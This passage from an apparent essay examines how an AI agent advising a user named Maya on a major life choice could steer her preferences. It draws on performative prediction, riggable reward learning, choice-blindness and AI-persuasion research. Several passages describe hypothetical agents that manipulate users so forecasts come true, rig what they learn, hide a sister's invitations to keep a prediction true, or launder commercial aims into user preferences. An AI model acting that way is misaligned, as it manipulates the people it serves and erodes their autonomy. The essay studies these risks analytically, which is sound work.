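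A forecaster could also score 0.185 without steering anyone. Suppose that everyone like Maya already has a fairly settled inclination, and that a careful agent studies its clients' inclinations until it can forecast each one's life with 90 per cent confidence. It will forecast research for about 41 per cent of them, family for 35 per cent and the community for 24 per cent. An agent that steered all its clients into research would look different, because nearly all of them would become scientists. But a steering agent could disregard its clients' inclinations and assign them to the three lives at random in the same proportions. It would then match the careful agent in score, calibration and the share of clients who end up in each life.

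### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Oskar Morgenstern raised a version of this problem for economics in 1928. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he argued that a published economic forecast would cause economic activity that made it wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast can still come true. A square graph shows why, with forecasts from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the outcomes they would cause from 0 to 1 up the side. If the curve relating them runs from the left edge to the right without a break, it must meet the diagonal at some point, and there the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

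The curve may meet the diagonal more than once. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers consult the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw money. With their formula, publishing a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 per cent makes that the actual probability of a run. The 10 and 90 per cent forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.18, so accuracy gives the newspaper no reason to prefer 10 per cent, even though the bank would then probably survive.

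Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if making it influences the outcome, as when a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges him more interest, which makes default more likely. They call a model performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other available model on the data that result from its use. A developer who retrains a stable model on those data gets the same model.

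Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Without those conditions, retraining may never settle, or it may settle on different models depending on where it starts. Suppose the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the frequency of runs that the last forecast caused. A forecast that starts at 50 per cent will drift down to 10, while one that starts at 70 will drift up to 90.

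An agent that learns about Maya as it helps her could settle in the same way. If it starts with a slight leaning towards research, it will show her more laboratories, observe more interest in research and become more confident. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data such a model generates give no reason to change it.

They also distinguish learning, which improves predictions by fitting the model to the world as it is, from steering, which improves them by changing the world to fit the model. Their formula splits a forecaster's score between the two. If the agent left Maya alone and forecast a 90 per cent chance of research, its average Brier score would be 1.035, far worse than the 0.655 it would get from the accurate forecast. Steering her improves the score by 0.85, to 0.185. The forecast poorly describes the Maya who first asked for help, and it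 succeeds only because the agent changes her.

When a forecaster can influence events only through what it publishes, it may also score better by exaggerating. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70 per cent if the forecast is 50 per cent, and rises by a fifth of a point for every point added to the forecast. A forecast of 75 per cent is exactly right and has an average squared error of 0.188. A forecast of about 83 per cent raises the true chance only to about 77 per cent, but its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183, because it makes the coin more predictable.

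Oesterheld and colleagues proved that cases like this exist for every strictly proper scoring rule. Under these rules, which include the Brier score, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true beliefs, as long as its report can't affect the outcome. In Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations, the best-scoring reports were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. Chan (2022) likewise found in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that strictly proper rules don't deter experts from manipulating events with their forecasts.

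Maya's agent has less reason to exaggerate, because it can influence her through the appointments it books and then report her chances accurately. Its forecast of 90 per cent would be honest, so a rule requiring honest forecasts would not stop it from steering her.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows in its main theorem that a learner can efficiently find forecasts that remain calibrated however they affect outcomes. These forecasts can pass many statistical tests, so someone who saw only the data might conclude that the forecaster was very good and had no influence. Perdomo also showed that a forecaster can pass all such tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Calibration is therefore no evidence that a forecaster did not influence its subjects, and it is little evidence that the forecasts are useful.

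*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the idea of stability from single models to mixtures of models. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about. An agent that predicted Maya would go into research and steered her into it would meet this aim.

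People sometimes make predictions in order to influence what happens. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that performative predictions occur whenever a model makes predictions about people, and distinguishes the need for accuracy from the desire for a particular outcome. A doctor who predicts that a patient will develop a disease hopes that treatment will prove the prediction wrong, and knows which outcome to aim for. Maya's agent has the same kind of influence, but if her three lives are all admissible, there is no particular outcome it ought to aim for.

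### Learning that can rig its own result

Besides forecasting, Maya's agent must find out what she wants and act on it, often at the same time. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents in this position. They learn a reward function, which assigns a score to each possible course of events, and try to score well by whichever one they end up learning. The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker is easier, and it earns 10 points if the answer was "banker", while becoming a doctor earns only 1 point if the answer was "doctor".

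If the parents agree, it doesn't matter which of them the child asks, because asking only reveals an answer that already exists. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this uninfluenceable. The environment fixes the probability of each reward function before the agent acts, and the agent learns from experience only which environment it is in.

Suppose instead that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can now choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the reward function the agent should expect to learn, averaged over the possibilities, depends on how the agent acts.

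Riggable learning can lead an agent to act in ways that make no sense under any goal it might learn. Suppose the child loses a point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 minus 1 is more than the single point available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues proved that a learning process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent's best policy certain to do worse than another policy by every reward function it could learn.

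In one simulation, Armstrong and colleagues also found that the agent refused to learn. Both parents would have said "doctor", the less rewarding career, and asking either of them would have committed the agent to it. If the agent asked neither, it remained half committed to each career and could expect 4.9 points by going straight for the money. It therefore avoided both parents, and it scored slightly below zero on the reward function that the researchers treated as correct.

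An agent can also influence what it learns without changing the average. In another of their examples, a coin toss determines which side an agent plays at chess and gives it the goal of making that side win. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to get the opposite goal. Each goal still has a probability of one half, but the agent now aims to lose, which is much easier. The agent that assigns its clients to lives by lot does something similar. It keeps the overall shares at 40, 35 and 25 per cent while deciding what each client comes to want.

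By this definition, the process by which the agent learns Maya's preferences is riggable, because steering changes the expected result from 40, 35 and 25 per cent to 90, 5 and 5. An agent that aims to satisfy whatever preferences she ends up with will also care which ones they are. Suppose that it can score 10 points by satisfying a preference for research, 6 for family and 4 for the community. It can expect 7.1 points if it leaves her alone, 9.5 if it steers her towards research, 6.1 towards family and 4.4 towards the community. The three targets were tied on accuracy, but an agent that aims to satisfy her will favour the life it finds easiest to provide. Even if steering her towards research did one point of harm that all three informed Mayas would regret, the agent could still expect 8.5 points, more than if it left her alone.

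Researchers have since moved closer to Maya's situation by allowing the person to change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even methods that account for people's mistakes and uncertainty have usually assumed that the way a person acts stays fixed. It studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning how to act. This is more realistic, but it still treats the person's reward function as something to recover from her behaviour.

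Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and reject the idea that a system simply discovers preferences that already exist. They argue that people construct preferences through interaction, so asking someone what she prefers is already an intervention. They want designers to govern a system's influence on how a person's preferences develop, so that the changes remain coherent, well grounded in evidence, acceptable to her on reflection and protected from manipulation.

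This describes the agent's position more accurately than the picture of a hidden reward function does. But Maya's path to each of her three lives could be coherent, well informed and acceptable to her on reflection, so most of these standards wouldn't distinguish between them. The standard about manipulation might rule out some ways of leading her, but applying it would require someone to say what an unmanipulated Maya would have been like, and her agent was going to affect her whatever it did.

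### What there is to learn

Uninfluenceable learning requires a right answer that is settled before the agent acts. On Railton's view, the facts about Maya may settle it. If they do, the right answer doesn't depend on whether the agent asks her first about science or about her sister, just as it doesn't matter which of two parents the agent asks when they agree. A careless agent might still learn the wrong answer, but designers would have a definite answer to protect from its influence.

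If Maya's idealized preferences are indeterminate, her temperament and history don't determine which life she would prefer. The agent can wait and see which life she comes to endorse, but its own actions affect what she endorses. Even if it asked better questions, it would not be discovering a preference that was already there.

Uninfluenceable learning is still possible for Maya. The definition allows the environment to fix probabilities instead of a single answer, so a designer could have the agent give each life a weight of one third, whatever it later observes. Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent learn what it would have learned if it had followed some default course, such as never being switched on. For her, this would yield 40, 35 and 25 per cent, and nothing the agent did afterwards could change those numbers.

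But these are facts about a stipulated rule or an imagined course of events, and neither shows which idealization represents Maya. In the simulations by Armstrong and colleagues, the mother's answer counts as correct because they chose asking her as the default. If they had chosen asking the father, his answer would have counted instead. So even when there is no determinate answer to learn, an agent can learn through a process it can't influence, as long as somebody else first decides what it is supposed to learn. This still protects Maya from a self-serving agent, but it leaves her dependent on the designer's decision.

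Learning a fact also differs formally from producing one. Someone trying to discover a settled fact can't expect, on average, to become more confident of a particular answer. If the agent gives research a probability of 40 per cent today, the evidence it gathers may raise or lower that figure, but the probability-weighted average of the possible results must still be 40 per cent. An agent whose plan will predictably raise the figure to 90 per cent isn't simply learning what Maya wants. Armstrong and colleagues show that uninfluenceable learning always has this property. But some learning that the agent can influence has it too, as in the chess example, so the property doesn't rule out that the agent is influencing her.

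They also warn that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, so its designers have to settle a great deal in advance. This is a problem for Maya, who would reasonably want to correct her agent as it goes along, because the agent can influence each correction she makes.

### Steering by design, by training and by accident

A company can build an agent to steer people's preferences. Suppose the laboratory pays a fee for each recruit, and the company instructs its agent to persuade suitable people to go into research. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, calls this kind of risk "preference laundering". A system gradually shifts what its users want in commercially or politically valuable directions, until its own objectives have become part of their preferences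 and it appears to be serving their wishes. Gârbacea supports personalized models and thinks safeguards can manage the danger. The paper presents preference laundering as a possibility but doesn't report measurements of it.

The comparison with money laundering is apt because laundering makes it hard to tell where money came from. After two years, Maya sincerely asks for help with her research career, and the company can point to her request. Normally a critic could answer that she wouldn't want this help if she were well informed and reasoning soundly. The critic can't say that here, because she would want it under one of her admissible idealizations.

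Training can also encourage steering that nobody intended, depending on where the data come from. An agent that learns to predict careers from old records of other people's lives can't improve its score by changing those people, because the records already exist. The incentive to steer appears when developers score an agent on what happens to people it has been helping. Selection can have the same effect without training. A company that releases twenty versions of an agent and keeps the one whose predictions most often come true may be selecting the version that steers best, even if every engineer believes they are selecting for insight.

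Training on approval creates a different incentive. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) contrasts systems that act as delegates, mirroring people's expressed preferences, with trustees, which reason about people's broader interests. It suggests that sycophantic models, which match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth, may be serving short-term preferences over long-term interests. An agent rewarded for Maya's approval next week would have a reason to agree with whatever she already leaned towards.

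Asking her to rate her life after ten years would not be a better test, because all three lives are self-ratifying: she would approve of whichever one she had lived. The strength of her approval could still differ. If scientists tend to rate their lives at 8 out of 10 and members of the religious community at 9, the agent has a reason to steer her towards the community. It would have the same incentive whether the community's ratings were higher because its members live better or because they regard complaining as a fault.

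An agent may also steer Maya when nobody has an incentive to do so. It has to book one visit first, and it might choose the laboratory only because the laboratory is free on Tuesday. Suppose that her interest in research, family and faith starts at 8, 7 and 5 points, and that her chance of ending up in each life is that interest's share of the total. If each visit adds 5 points to the interest it concerns, booking the laboratory first raises the chance of research from 40 to 52 per cent. Booking her family or the community first lowers it to 32 per cent. An agent that picked the first visit at random, in proportion to each client's interests, would leave the average chance of research at 40 per cent over many clients like Maya. But it would still move each client's chance by 8 or 12 percentage points, and any policy of booking the next visit according to the client's latest interests would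 build on that change.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, treat such effects as a by-product of systems that change people's behaviour. They distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. An accident like the Tuesday booking clearly changes preferences but hardly seems manipulative. It is harder to say whether the change is permissible, since the agent had to book something.

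The causes can also combine. A chance booking may give the agent a slight leaning towards research, retraining may strengthen it, and the company may then notice the laboratory's fees and decide to leave the system alone. It would then be hard to say whether the company designed the steering.

### Keeping her where the agent predicted

Maya asked about the next ten years, so an agent that predicts research has to account for the possibility that she will change her mind. If she has a 5 per cent chance of leaving research each year, her chance of still being in it after ten years is about 60 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, the agent would have to reduce her yearly chance of leaving to about 1 per cent. An agent with a stake in the accuracy of its long-range forecasts therefore has a reason to influence her first decision and to make her less likely to reconsider it.

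In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) warns that an AI delegate could act on a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing her ability to revise it. Maya's agent could do this while following her instructions closely. She says she wants to do well in research, so it fills her evenings with seminars, introduces her to other scientists and summarizes only the news that bears on her work. A few years later she is still free to leave research, but she has lost touch with most of the people who might have made her want to.

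Ruan argues that satisfying a preference a system has induced is not the same as the flourishing that comes with an informed, reflectively endorsed and revisable commitment. Maya's commitment to research could easily be informed and endorsed, so the main question is whether she can still revise it. Gârbacea describes a gentler way for her to lose that ability. A system that satisfies someone's current preferences too well may remove the friction that would have led her to question them, and Gârbacea thinks autonomy requires the capacity to form, evaluate and revise preferences as well as to have them satisfied. Both arguments are conceptual, and neither paper measures how often delegates have this effect.

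It would be unreasonable to object to every loss of flexibility, because nobody can commit to anything without narrowing her options. A serious research career takes up most of a person's time, and so would raising children or joining a religious community. The narrowing is objectionable when it comes from something the agent added to keep its prediction true, rather than from the life Maya has chosen. Long hours at the laboratory are part of the career. But if the agent stopped mentioning her sister's invitations because Maya tends to come back from those visits unsure about her work, it would be adding a restriction that the career doesn't require.

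## Evidence on how fixed considered preferences are and how easily they move

How much room Maya's agent has to steer her depends on how many outcomes a real person's reflection could reach, and on whether someone else can move that person among them without the person noticing. Nobody has measured either for a decision as large as Maya's, but psychologists have studied smaller versions of both questions. Since 2025, several groups have also tested how well AI systems predict individual people and how far they can shift opinions.

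### Defending a choice one didn't make

Choice blindness is a person's failure to notice that she has received something other than what she chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed at once in 46 of these 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including people who later claimed to have suspected something raised the figure to at most 26 per cent.

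Making the two faces less alike didn't help people notice the switch. Independent raters found the explanations of switched choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real ones. Some people praised a feature that only the rejected face had.

Perhaps people paid little attention when choosing the prettier of two strangers, because little depended on the choice. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used moral questions instead. They stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate 12 statements, for example that the government should not be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two of the statements, so that someone who had opposed the monitoring now appeared to support it. Participants corrected a little under half of the reversals, and 69 per cent of participants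 accepted at least one. They corrected reversals more often when their rating had been extreme than when it had been moderate, but they still missed about a third when it had been at the very end of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral convictions in general were no more likely to correct a reversal than anyone else.

The effect also appears in politics, with less consistent consequences. During a Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013) altered people's answers on issues that divided the two main coalitions, and people detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017) ran a similar study in Argentina but, unlike the Swedish researchers, found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also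 less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so a false answer may not feel quite like one's own. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made voters see themselves as more open to rival candidates, but claimed only a momentary effect.

For Maya, it matters more whether the altered answers last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people at a Swedish university to rate political proposals on a 100-point scale, then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the midpoint. People corrected 48 per cent of the altered answers. They rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and a week later. Compared with ratings of proposals whose answers had not been altered, ratings of the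 others had shifted towards the false answer by about 13 points in the first session and about 5 points after a week.

Those averages include the answers that people had corrected, which hardly moved. Of the altered answers they had accepted, 41 per cent were still on the wrong side of the midpoint a week later, compared with 12 per cent of the unaltered answers. The 41 per cent figure somewhat overstates the trick's effect, because people tended to accept changes to opinions they had been less sure of. The average shift of 5 points doesn't have this problem, since the software chose which answers to alter at random.

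Half the participants also had to explain why they held the view shown to them. Among accepted answers, explaining added nearly 10 points to the immediate shift. A second experiment with 232 people reproduced the main results. The effect doesn't always last, however. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study of faces in which the change in preference had disappeared after a week.

People may partly be remembering the false answer as their own. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants who had not noticed that experimenters altered an answer later changed their original answer 70 per cent of the time, nearly always in the direction of the alteration. They changed 19 per cent of the answers that the experimenters had left alone.

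These experiments are a poor model of what Maya's agent would do, because the experimenters lied to people about their own answers and the agent doesn't have to lie to her. Someone who accepts a false record of her opinion may also just be trusting the record. The experiments are better evidence about what Maya could learn by introspection. Even if she gives fluent and sincere reasons for wanting a research career, that doesn't show they led her to want it.

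### Prices built on an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, reported a case in which people seemed to have no prior preference that their answers could misreport. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of several products, such as a cordless keyboard and a bottle of wine, at an arbitrary price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with digits above the median named prices 57 to 107 per cent higher than the others did.

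Nearly everyone would still pay more for the better bottle of wine than for the ordinary one, whatever their digits. Ariely and his co-authors concluded that people may start from an arbitrary value and then keep later values consistent with it. If preferences about whole lives worked like this, Maya's could be coherent and still depend on an accidental starting point.

Later experiments make this less likely. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) tested the effect with common consumer goods and with lotteries, and found it much weaker. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated another of the original experiments, in which an arbitrary number influenced how much people wanted to be paid for listening to an unpleasant noise, and also found a weaker effect. So arbitrary numbers may sometimes influence valuations, but the large effects among the business students are a bad guide to how much.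 Maya's preferences may also be harder to move than theirs, because she has thought about her parents for thirty years, while most people have never had to price a keyboard.

### What stays the same for years

Long-term studies of political attitudes suggest more stability than the experiments with conjuring tricks do. Strandberg and colleagues report that Sears and Funk (1990) found people's party affiliation stayed the same over almost four decades. Only a minority of their attitudes on particular issues fluctuated, and those changed gradually and consistently.

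People also hold on to political beliefs when they read good arguments against them. In *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, 40 people had their brains scanned while they read challenges to statements they had agreed with. The strength of their belief fell by an average of 0.31 points for political statements and 1.28 points for non-political ones, to which they were less attached. About seven weeks later, political beliefs were still 0.20 points weaker than at the start, and non-political beliefs were 0.75 points weaker.

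Personal values are closer to what concerns Maya than party loyalty is. Psychologists often measure them with Shalom Schwartz's survey, which asks how important people find things like achievement, tradition, security and the welfare of those close to them. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed several thousand New Zealand adults for three years and found that those who gave a value more weight than other people did at the start mostly still did at the end.

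This is good evidence against the idea that people's values change easily from week to week. It doesn't show that Maya's decision has one answer, because stable values could still leave the decision open. She might rate achievement and her family's welfare equally highly at thirty and again at forty. Research would then serve one of those values and living near her parents would serve the other. The survey measures how much she cares about each, and she already knows that she cares about both.

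Stability over decades is also hard to interpret, since most people stay in similar surroundings with similar friends. Sears and Funk's participants didn't have an agent rearranging whom they met. Their attitudes might have stayed stable even with such an agent, but we can't learn that from data on people living ordinary lives.

### How well a model predicts one person

If reflection could lead a person to almost any view, her answers should be hard to predict. Researchers have recently tested this with digital twins, AI models that imitate a particular person using a lot of information about her. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) summarizes two of the main projects. In one, Park and colleagues (2024) built twins from interviews and surveys, then had them answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, without seeing the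 people's own answers. The twins matched people's answers 86 per cent as well as the people matched their own when they retook the survey.

The comparison with a retest matters because people don't always give the same answer twice, and no model can be expected to match both answers. The other project, Twin-2K-500, collected more than 500 responses from each person. Its twins predicted 71.7 per cent of new answers correctly, about 87.7 per cent of the retest benchmark, which implies that the people themselves repeated only about 82 per cent of their answers. The twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested, so a twin can answer many questions as the person would and still respond differently to a situation.

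These scores don't measure how much of the accuracy comes from knowing the person. Many questions have an answer that most people give, and a model can do well by giving it every time. The same issue arises in medicine, where doctors sometimes have to guess what an unconscious patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) pooled 16 studies and found that relatives and other representatives correctly predicted a patient's treatment choices in hypothetical situations 68 per cent of the time. Smucker and colleagues (2000) found that assuming each elderly patient wanted what most such patients wanted worked about as well, so knowing the patient personally may add little accuracy.

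Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a more personal predictor, a language model trained further on the patient's own writing, such as e-mails and medical records, but did not test it. A test would have to use patients who could still answer, and would compare the model's predictions with what they said at the time. Even if the model did well, the test would not show whether it could predict what those patients would have wanted after long and informed reflection, which is the question Maya's agent has to answer.

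The agent would learn nothing about that even from a twin that matched Maya perfectly. All three of her informed selves start from the Maya who exists now, so they are all consistent with the twin's predictions of what she would say today.

### Two agents for the same person

In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), Ellis and Huang had 267 Americans each make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions telling an AI agent how to make similar choices for them. For each person, the researchers gave one agent the 13 choices and another the instructions. The participants then chose a lottery from each of 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with the agents' predictions.

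The agent with the past choices matched 74 per cent of the new ones, the agent with the written instructions matched 71 per cent, and an agent with no information about the person matched 65 per cent. Information about the person therefore improved the prediction by 6 to 9 percentage points, a fairly modest gain. As few as two past choices could be as useful as the person's full written instructions. Ellis and Huang got similar results when they replaced the model, Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.4.

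Most of the gap seems to arise because people have difficulty describing what they want. When an AI wrote the instructions after looking at a person's choices, the resulting agent matched 73 per cent, about as well as the agent given the choices themselves. Results also varied between people. The choices worked better for 46 per cent of participants, the instructions worked better for 28 per cent, and the two agents tied for the rest.

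Some participants were harder to predict because their choices didn't fit together as standard theory requires. Suppose someone prefers a certain prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one. If both chances are divided by four, the choice is between a 25 per cent chance of the smaller prize and a 20 per cent chance of the larger. According to expected utility theory, which values a gamble by weighting each outcome by its probability, she should still choose the smaller prize, but many people switch. Three-quarters of the participants showed at least one pattern of this kind. Each further instance lowered the accuracy of the agent with the instructions by about 4 points and that of the agent with the choices by about 2.6.

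The more accurate agent may not serve such a person better. Her instructions might express a rule she would like to follow, and her choices might show the habits that keep her from following it. Ellis and Huang count an agent as right when it predicts what she later chose, which is reasonable in a study of prediction. An agent that has to idealize her preferences can't use that test, because part of its job is to correct her choices. It would have to decide whether the rule or the habit is the mistake, and two careful designers could easily decide differently.

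The participants were also bad at telling which agent was more accurate about their preferences. They had to hand over some of their decisions to one of the two, and when one was more accurate, only 56 per cent of people picked it, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. People choosing lotteries get little feedback on which agent is more accurate, and Maya would get less.

### AI in an argument

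The evidence so far covers only AI's predictions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how far AI can change people's views, in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

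The researchers gave the humans every encouragement. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the topics themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. This is how far each group moved people's ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated:

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
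|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. Forty-three of the debaters came back for another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then reached 9.7 points, still about 4 fewer than the AI.

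The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words a message with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of true claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much of what the partner said was false.

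A fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could give it any part of a £1 bonus. An AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

These are large effects for such short conversations, but they faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the proposals again. Among these people, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

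If a very persuasive AI leaves people within two points of where they would have been, their considered opinions may rest on something a conversation doesn't change. That could be reassuring for Maya, but the participants had only one conversation, while her agent would talk to her and book her visits every week for years. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the things nobody has tested. People might get used to an AI's arguments, or each new conversation might come before the effect of the last one had worn off.

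The earlier illustration used an invented figure of 90 per cent for the reliability of Maya's agent, and none of the evidence in this section supports a figure like it. A 13-point shift in agreement with a policy isn't a 13-point change in the chance that someone will move to another city.

### Help with writing

An agent can influence someone without arguing with her. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants, who wrote their views on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some of them wrote with an AI that offered to finish their sentences and that the researchers had set up to favour one side. In a separate survey afterwards, those participants' opinions had moved towards that side.

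The final version came out in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the shift was almost half a point on a five-point scale. The views of people who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted, so reading them was enough. Yet about three-quarters of those who had the AI's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people that the AI can make mistakes, as chatbots already do, left them about as susceptible.

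This is closer to Maya's situation than the persuasion experiments are, since she expects help and isn't watching for an argument. But the researchers measured opinions just after the writing task, and Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up gives some reason to expect that much of the shift would fade.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. People who write alone search their memory for something to say, but when an opinionated AI completes their sentences, they spend more of their time judging and building on its suggestions. A writer may reject every bad suggestion and feel fully in control, yet never think of the things she would have remembered on her own. If Maya drafts a letter to her sister about the move and the agent keeps suggesting sentences about the laboratory, she may never get to what she would miss by moving.

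Letters that an agent writes for Maya could also mislead the people who receive them. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports five studies in which 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and other people rated the writers' apparent opinions. The researchers also trained models to distort writers' positions less. Maya's agent might make her sound keener on research than she is, and the scientists who answer would then encourage an enthusiasm she hadn't expressed.

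People sometimes defer to an AI even about what they can see for themselves. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in about 33 per cent of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3 per cent of those where it agreed. The AI was biased, and the researchers found that working with it made people's own judgements more biased. These participants could see each disagreement and decide whether to give in, which the people using the autocomplete mostly could not.

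### What turns up in real conversations

Experiments show what an AI can do when somebody sets it up to persuade, but most people's conversations with AI aren't like that. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were both at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read and classify the conversations. They had first checked, on a smaller set, that the main model's severity ratings were nearly always within one level of a human reader's.

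They looked for conversations that could lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or act in ways that don't fit her values. They called this disempowerment potential, since a transcript seldom shows what happened afterwards. Severe potential was rare. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations for false beliefs, the most common kind, and in between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent for each of the other two. An example of severe potential for value judgements is a user who routinely leaves moral questions to the AI and says that she trusts only its guidance.

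Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. Maya's request would fall in the first group. In some conversations in that group, the AI wrote whole romantic messages and advised users when to send them, and users came straight back for the next one.

The researchers then searched for signs that harm had occurred. They found signs of false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and signs of actions that didn't fit the person's values in 0.018 per cent. The second group included conversations in which people had sent a message the AI wrote and then come back to say things like "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no cases in which an AI had distorted someone's value judgements.

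Sharma and colleagues point out that people who regret something may never return to tell the AI, so the study's figures are probably too low. A more basic problem is that the researchers identified harm largely by regret or resentment, and someone whose values have changed may feel neither. All three of Maya's possible lives are self-ratifying, so she could be led into any of them without writing anything this method would detect, even if it covered more of her conversations.

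Another problem is that the definition compares a person's judgement with her own authentic values. If Maya's admissible idealizations disagree, it isn't clear which values a researcher should compare her new judgement with. The comparison does make sense for the user who regretted the romantic message, and she made it herself.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The researchers don't know whether such conversations please people at the expense of their longer-term interests or whether many people really want to defer. These conversations also became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't say why, but the kind of people who send feedback may have changed.

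### An experiment on longer reflection

None of these studies shows where long and informed reflection would end. They measure brief changes in ordinary attitudes, mostly about subjects the participants would not otherwise have been thinking about. An opinion that moves 13 points in 15 minutes and then mostly moves back might rest on something deep in the person, or it might just follow whatever the person heard most recently. The studies of stability are also limited, because hardly anyone in them was reflecting at length.

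A more informative experiment would recruit people with a real decision ahead of them, such as whether to take up research in another city or stay near their families. Over six months, two randomly assigned groups would get the same reading, visits and conversations, but one would start with the research material and the other with the family material. A comparison group would get none of it, to show how often people change their minds anyway. All participants would state their preference at the start, halfway through, and at the end, before acting on it. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 40 per cent choosing research, the experimenters would need about 390 people in each of the first two groups.

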